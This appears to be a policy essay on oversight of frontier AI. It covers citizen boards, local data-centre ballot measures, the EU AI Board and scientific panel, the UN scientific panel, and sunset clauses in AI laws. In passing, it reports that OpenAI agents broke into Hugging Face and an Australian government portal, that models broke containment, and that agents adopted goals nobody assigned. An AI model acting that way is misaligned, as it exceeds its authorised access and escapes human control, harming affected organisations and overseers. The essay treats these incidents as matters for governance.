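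The case is weaker evidence that lay members can judge a technical danger correctly. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had both the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. The board might well have reached the same decision if the data had been wrong. This problem would be worse for a board that heard from AI companies, because the companies hold most of the data.

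A city council could copy Cambridge's hearings, citizens' board and narrow pause, but it would have far less power over an AI developer than Cambridge had over Harvard, which could not easily move its laboratories and professors out of the city. A developer can rent chips in another state and continue a training run there from a saved copy of the weights, often without moving any staff.

An escaped microbe would probably have infected people in Cambridge first, which gave residents a strong claim to decide. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and entered a government portal in Australia, people who lived near the computers faced no special danger. An AI review board would also have no equivalent of the NIH guidelines to adopt, because evaluators have not settled how to measure whether a powerful model is safe.

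Cities can still take evidence, as New York's council did in October, but the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause would stop them from imposing their own safety duties.

### Data centres on the ballot

Local governments have much firmer control over where companies build data centres. Elected councillors or county commissioners usually decide on a permit after reading the application and hearing from residents, and their decision binds the developer. A county in the Atlanta suburbs put a $17 billion project on hold by imposing a 180-day moratorium in May 2025, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June that year. It cautioned that construction was booming, so more disputes did not necessarily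 mean that each community had become more hostile.

On 3 November 2026, voters made many of these decisions themselves. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states and reports that voters favored new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other totals are higher because they cover different periods or measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50 measures over the whole year.

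The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the results, since many of the measures were limits rather than bans. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Other places adopted short moratoria or required voters to approve large projects. Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. A Kansas measure banned for ten years any site that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

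More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). An organiser in northern Florida said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Water use and pollution were also common complaints. These concerns do not depend on what the computers do. For example, a data centre that trains a frontier model can use as much power as one that answers customers' questions.

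Even a 25-megawatt cap on a site would allow a frontier training run. If each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site can power 20,000 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A company that wanted to finish sooner could look for a larger site in another county or use one it already has.

State law often protects projects that already have their permits. The National Law Review adds that existing sites may become more valuable because they will face less new competition. The votes could therefore favour companies that have already secured a lot of computing power. If enough places refuse new sites, the whole industry will grow more slowly, which is also the aim of Sanders's federal moratorium bill. But control over local permits does not let a council see a company's training logs or influence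 its safety tests.

### The European AI Board and the scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created two advisory bodies that deal with frontier models. One of them, the European AI Board, has one representative from each member state, and the European Commission's AI Office provides its secretariat (European Commission's *Article 65*). The Board cannot give orders to companies, and researchers cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describe its tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

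The Board learns about incidents mainly from the Commission. Officials were due to give it a technical presentation on the recent AI incidents on 17 September, eight weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to TRT Haber's *AB ülkeleri yapay zeka kurallarını görüşecek*. The Board also discussed the Commission's enforcement work that day, and met again on 18 November. These meetings keep national governments informed, but at one every couple of months they are too infrequent for the Board to follow a training run.

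The scientific panel has more technical knowledge and limited power to make the AI Office respond. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the AI Act took effect. They serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel can obtain a company's documents. To request them, the member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company, but only the rapporteur and the members contributing to the task may read them, which can be just three people.

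The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Members can prepare one on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel, at least 31 members, must approve it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert on the second ground could lead to heavier duties for a model that had avoided them because its developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train it.

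Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the case. It can ask for more information before the two weeks start. If it decides to act, it must first inform the Board, and can then demand documents, evaluate the model or seek changes from the company. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. Adding that requirement would be simple and would make warnings harder to ignore.

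The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning one. Members held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. An alert might have added little, because the AI Office was already questioning both companies.

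Lawyers disagree about how far those inquiries can go. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the panel could warn the AI Office about a dangerous model in training, but the office might have no power to act before the model escaped.

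### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel writes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs on non-military AI. Its reports may inform but not prescribe policy. UN staff support the scientific work but do not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

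When the panel first met in March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they had a few months to agree on working methods, form working groups and write an assessment (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They finished a preliminary report in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in early July, and a fuller one is due in 2027.

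OpenAI's disclosure came two weeks after Geneva. The panel chose the attack as the subject of its first thematic brief, which warned about agents adopting goals nobody had assigned. Members compared the incident with wider research on misaligned agents and with safety practices in fields such as aviation and medicine. They distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. The panel published an advance unedited version of the brief on 21 September, two months after the disclosure, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

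The panel relied largely on published accounts of the attack, and Guterres afterwards encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The European panel has a much stronger way to get documents than encouragement, since its process at least ends in a formal request from the Commission.

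On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. The brief therefore probably did not prompt the declaration, though both may have helped draw attention to the subject.

### Slow, packed or ignored

The councils differ in who chooses them and in what they can make others do.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What it can see | How fast it has acted or must act | Who has to follow it |
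|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge City Council | City voters | Testimony, then laboratory visits by its committee | Pause two weeks after the first hearing, ordinance seven months later | Laboratories in the city |
| Cambridge review board | City manager | University reports and laboratory plans on request | Four months of study | Nobody, but the council adopted its proposals |
| Local councils deciding on data centres | Local voters | Permit applications and public comments | Varies, and some can impose a moratorium while they decide | Developers that want to build there |
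| European AI Board | Each member state sends one person | Briefings from the Commission | Met on 17 September and 18 November | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees | No deadline to issue an alert, then two weeks for the AI Office | The AI Office must consider an alert |
| UN panel | UN General Assembly | Published material and what others volunteer | Two months for its first brief | Nobody |

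Setting up a council takes a long time, but an existing one can act fairly quickly. The UN panel published its brief 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure, less time than the bank rescue's inspector general needed to take office. Existing panels are not always that quick, however. The EU panel had existed for seven weeks when OpenAI made its announcement, and it held its special meeting with Virkkunen 80 days later.

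Whoever appoints a council can fill it with friendly or undemanding members. Zenner (2025) reports in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed the Commission to reserve places on the scientific panel by nationality. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had an expert on frontier models and wanted the best researchers regardless of nationality. The rules let the Commission leave a national place empty if no applicant is qualified. The Commission also decides whether to renew each member's two-year term, so members who hope to stay may hesitate to embarrass it. A single longer term would remove that worry.

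Good experts are scarce, so some sit on more than one panel. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, as a member of the EU panel. Legislators who hear the same warning from both panels should not treat it as two fully independent opinions.

A more serious objection is that councils blur responsibility, an objection Rosenbacke and colleagues raise about committees in general. If the AI Office closed an alert and the model later caused harm, the panel could say it had given its warning, the AI Office could say it had followed the procedure, and the Board could say it only advises. Cambridge largely avoided this problem because the review board advised, nine councillors voted in public, and one official, the health commissioner, could close a laboratory. A legislature can copy that arrangement by naming the official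 who must answer a panel's warning and setting a deadline for the reply.

In a hurried debate, an advisory panel could give legislators and council members a source of facts other than the government and the developer. Neither the EU panel nor the UN panel has that job now. The EU panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, and the UN panel writes for governments in general. The European Parliament can read the EU panel's published opinions, but the Commission's rules give Parliament no right to ask the panel questions during an emergency.

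A legislature could create that right and require a short written answer within 48 hours, including any disagreement among the panel's members. That is enough time to identify which claims in a minister's speech have evidence behind them, but not to investigate an accident. The panel would need regular access to developers' test results before the emergency, so that members were already familiar with them by the day of the vote.

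## Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Legislators who must vote before they have much evidence can set a date for deciding again. A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Laws also use three weaker devices. An expiry date on a single order ends that order but leaves officials free to issue others. A compulsory review requires a report on how a law is working, but the law continues whatever the report finds. A continuation vote requires legislators to decide at intervals whether a power should continue.

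| Device | Who must act for the power to survive | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature and, in the United States, normally the president | The law or power ends |
| Expiry of a single order | The official who can renew the order | The order ends, but the power to issue orders remains |
| Compulsory review | Nobody | The power continues |
| Continuation vote | A majority in the chamber or chambers the law names | It depends on the wording |

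The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows that weaker forms of expiry date and compulsory review may have little effect. A president's declaration of emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Congress ignored that duty for decades without penalty.

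### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Members introduced the final bill on 23 October. The House passed it the next day by 357 to 66, and the Senate passed it the day after by 98 to 1. In return for this speed, members who worried about civil liberties obtained a sunset clause, under which sixteen surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005.

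| When Congress acted | New expiry date | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 and February 2006 | 3 February, then 10 March 2006 | Two extensions of about five weeks while senators held out for changes |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Made 14 provisions permanent and kept two temporary, along with a related power from 2004 |
| December 2009, February 2010 and February 2011 | 28 February 2010, 28 February 2011, then 27 May 2011 | Three extensions without changes |
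| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | Four more years without changes (Senate 72–23, House 250–153) |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | Ended the bulk collection of phone records (House 338–88, Senate 67–32) |
| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Three more months, in a temporary spending law |

The three powers that remained temporary let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone, demand business records, and watch a foreign suspect with no known link to a terrorist group.

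Only the 2006 and 2015 renewals changed the law much. In 2011 the government was already secretly using the business records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. It had prepared a classified summary for members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not circulate it to the rest of the House. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of the programme in 2013. A federal privacy board then reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the 2015 deadline forced a vote, members knew far more than they had in 2011, in large part because of the leak.

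The powers lapsed in 2020, although both chambers voted that year to keep them in some form. The House voted 278–136 on 11 March to renew them with changes, but the Senate did not act before they expired on 15 March. In May the Senate passed its own version 80–16. President Trump threatened a veto, House leaders cancelled their vote, and Congress never finished the bill. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

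### The Coronavirus Act 2020

British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill, more than 300 pages long, on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed it through all its stages on 23 March without a recorded vote on the bill as a whole. The Lords passed it on 25 March, and it became law that day. Most of the temporary powers would expire after two years. Under pressure from MPs, ministers added a Commons vote every six months on whether those powers "should not yet expire". If MPs voted no, ministers would have 21 days to end them.

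MPs voted to keep the temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed to keep them without a recorded vote in October 2021. The first debate lasted 90 minutes. Each motion covered all the powers together, so an MP could reject one only by also voting against help for courts and hospitals. One of the powers let police detain people who might be infectious. By the second vote, the Crown Prosecution Service had reviewed the prosecutions brought under that power and found them all unlawful.

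Ministers could end individual provisions, and they ended a dozen in July 2021 and seven more, including the detention power, by the end of that year. Most of the rest lapsed in March 2022, though ministers kept a few for another six months. The regular votes may have encouraged ministers to give up powers they no longer needed, because they had to defend the remaining ones each time.

A "no" vote would also have had less effect than many people assumed, because ministers had imposed the lockdowns in England mainly under a 1984 public health law that the six-monthly votes did not cover. An expiry date on an AI emergency power could likewise have less effect than intended, because the export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic would remain available after the newer power had lapsed.

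### Real review or routine renewal

The largest trial of sunset clauses took place in American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within five years 35 other states had followed. These laws set dates on which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time and seldom led to the closure of an important agency.

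Texas has kept its system and takes it more seriously than most. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency, usually every 12 years. The legislature votes after the commission's staff publish a report and the public comments at a hearing. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies this way and merged others. The number of closures is an imperfect measure of success, because a review can improve an agency that survives it, and legislators might have closed some of the agencies anyway.

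Research on sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws has reached mixed conclusions. John Finn, who compared several countries' laws in 2010, doubted that the clauses produced the careful debate their supporters promised. John Ip found a more varied record in 2013. Canada provides the clearest case of a legislature making a real decision when powers were due to expire. Its 2001 anti-terrorism law created powers to compel testimony and make preventive arrests. Both would lapse after five years unless both chambers voted to extend them. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension. The police had never made a preventive arrest under the law. Parliament restored both powers in 2013.

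None of this research shows what would have happened to the same laws without an expiry date. A government may accept a sunset clause to secure a power that the legislature would have refused to make permanent. That possibility weakens the case for treating the clause as a safeguard.

Expiry dates on spending have even less force. Congress often authorises funding for a programme for a few years and then keeps funding it after the authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office counted about $516 billion of such spending in 2024.

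### Review dates in AI laws and bills

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on compulsory reviews. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to reconsider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must report on the system of supervision by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and then repeat both reports every four years. The Act stays in force whatever those reports conclude.

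The Commission's power to change parts of the Act, including the compute threshold, lasts for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end. Deadlock would therefore leave the power in place, rather than ending it as it would under an American sunset clause.

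Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a temporary testing programme in the Energy Department to prepare for a permanent law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on its test results, and update it every year. Congress would have the plan and at least five updates before the final year began, far more evidence than members had at most of the PATRIOT Act votes.

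The bill's ban on deploying advanced systems outside the programme, which is backed by a fine of at least $1 million a day, has no expiry date of its own, so it could remain in force after the programme ends. A court would probably not require companies to join a programme that no longer existed, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that ends the ban when the programme ends.

### Three years in the Great American AI Act draft

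Under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the ban on state laws about model development, the developers' duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the system of outside audits would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The protection for whistleblowers would be permanent, but it covers only people who report breaches of federal AI law, which would impose fewer duties once the other provisions lapsed.

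This arrangement gives both sides a reason to seek renewal, because developers would want to keep the ban on state laws and supporters of regulation would want to keep the federal duties. If Congress did nothing, states could enforce their own laws again, so the public might still have some protection. A time limit had already become a bargaining point by then. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

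The ban on state laws would begin at once, but developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. States would therefore lose their power for three years in return for about two years of those federal duties.

Congress would also have little evidence when it had to decide. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the first yearly report to Congress would be due on 1 January 2028, the same day as the first safety plans. The second, a year later, would be the only one to cover a full year of the new system before the vote. The third would be due on 1 January 2030, the day the law lapsed.

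The expiry clauses could also allow companies to destroy evidence. Developers and auditors would have to keep audit reports for five years, but that duty is in the section that lapses after three. A company could argue that it was free to delete the reports once the section had lapsed. Congress could prevent this by making the duty to keep reports outlast the rest of the section.

Critics disagree about whether three years is too long or too short. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and feared that states would be unable to respond to new dangers (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three years could be too short for the federal agency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues that the government needs to start building technical expertise well before a crisis,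 and that even an administration with little interest in AI safety could leave a useful legal framework to a later one (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). But an administration that disliked the duties could enforce them weakly and wait for them to expire. Engineers might also hesitate to join an office whose main work could end so soon. The draft authorised $100 million a year for that office only from 2027 to 2029 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

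The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Individual emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days, but the power to issue them and the ban on new state duties would continue until Congress repealed them. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires regular reviews, including a yearly one of the rules for safety plans, but none has to cover whether the ban on state duties is still justified. Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws remain in force, which makes an expiry date for the ban less important. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text.

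### Frequent review and the risk of deadlock

A law on frontier AI can go out of date within a year or two, so legislators have good reason to reconsider it often. In a 2007 article, the law professor Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators can act early and correct mistakes once they know more. But a temporary law can also lapse by accident each time it reaches an expiry date.

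The PATRIOT Act gives a rough idea of the risk. Congress met eight of its ten deadlines, missing one in 2015 by about two days and another in March 2020. If Congress renewed an AI power on time at the same rate, a power that expired every year would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through five renewals without a gap (0.8^5 = 0.33), compared with an 80 per cent chance for a power with a single deadline after five years. Ten deadlines for one law are a small sample, and the chance would change with the politics, but more deadlines would still mean more opportunities to miss one.

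Even a law with broad support can lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, partly because Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, wanted changes that other members opposed. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have extended it to 2035.

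A deadline also gives power to people who want something unrelated. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, held up a bill to renew the state medical board and several other boards. He wanted the governor to call a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the boards, but neither of Patrick's main bills passed.

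The danger of an expiry date depends on who gains when the provision ends. Developers would gain if a duty to report incidents lapsed, and 41 senators or a president's veto could be enough to block its renewal. Duties like that are better made permanent and reviewed regularly. A ban on state AI laws is a better candidate for expiry, because states can resume protecting the public when it ends. An emergency power is the hardest case, because its expiry would protect companies from abuse of the power but could leave officials unable to stop a dangerous training run.

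Congress could also put the expiry date on a company's permission to operate instead of on the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI companies. The charters would need renewal every ten years, with congressional approval for companies worth $1 billion or more. If Congress had to approve each renewal, deadlock could stop the company from operating while the rules stayed in place. That would protect the public from congressional inaction better than an expiring law would, but it would let a minority of senators threaten a company that had broken no rule.

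### Staggered dates, early reports and short extensions

Staggered expiry dates let legislators reject one power without endangering the others. British MPs lacked that choice during the pandemic. But staggering creates more deadlines, and members may pay less attention to each. Staggering is most useful for powers that differ in severity, such as an order that takes effect without notice and one that follows a hearing.

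An independent report would have helped at most of the PATRIOT Act votes, but such a report has to arrive early enough for members to use it. In May 2015, less than two weeks before the expiry deadline, the Justice Department's inspector general published a review of how the FBI had used the business records power between 2007 and 2009. The events it described were by then at least five years old. A law can require the report several months before the vote and give its author a right to the agency's files. Without that right, the author may be able to repeat only what the agency has chosen to disclose.

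An automatic short extension reduces the harm from a missed deadline, but members may treat the later date as the real deadline. Congress can discourage this by extending the power only in reduced form. For example, existing orders could remain in force for 60 days while any new order needed a judge's approval. Congress should grant those 60 days in every case, because an extension that one chamber could cancel by vote could fail under the *Chadha* ruling, which denies such votes legal force.

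A short extension does not stop a Senate minority from blocking a vote. Congress can write rules into the law that guarantee a vote in each chamber and limit debate, so that a simple majority in the Senate is enough to pass a renewal. The president could still veto it. Of these remedies, the early report does most to improve the decision, and the guaranteed vote does most to prevent deadlock.

### A renewal calendar for an invented power

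Suppose an emergency law takes effect on 1 March 2027. The agency's power to stop a training run without notice expires on 1 March 2028, and its power to stop one after a hearing expires on 1 July 2029. Developers' duties to report incidents and keep records are permanent. Each expiring power has a guaranteed vote and the reduced 60-day extension.

| Date | What happens | What legislators learn |
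|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | The agency files its first six-month report | The warnings it received, what it did about each, and the result of a practice order |
| 10 October 2027 | The agency stops a training run for 20 days without notice | Its written reasons, within three days |
| 1 December 2027 | An independent inspector reports | Whether the logs supported the order, what the stop cost, and whether the developer fixed the fault |
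| 15 January 2028 | Committees hold an open hearing and a closed one | The developer's objections and the technical staff's answers |
| 15 February 2028 | Both chambers vote on orders without notice | No new evidence, so members have a month to consider the hearings |
| 1 March 2029 | The inspector reports again | Whether the fault returned in later models, and how the agency used any other orders |
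| 15 April 2029 | Committees hold hearings for the new Congress | Whether orders after a hearing came too late to prevent harm |
| 1 June 2029 | Both chambers vote on orders after a hearing | Two years of agency reports and both inspections |

If Congress did not renew the power to act without notice, the reduced version would last until 30 April 2028. The second power expires in July 2029 because a new Congress and president take office that January, and a March deadline would give them little time to study the evidence.

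The calendar would be less informative if the agency never used its power. Legislators could not tell from the absence of orders whether developers had become more careful, no serious danger had arisen, or the agency had missed the warning signs. The inspector would have to compare the warnings that led to no order with the developers' logs. If the logs contained serious incidents that had never reached the agency, Congress would have a reason to improve reporting before deciding that the power was unnecessary.
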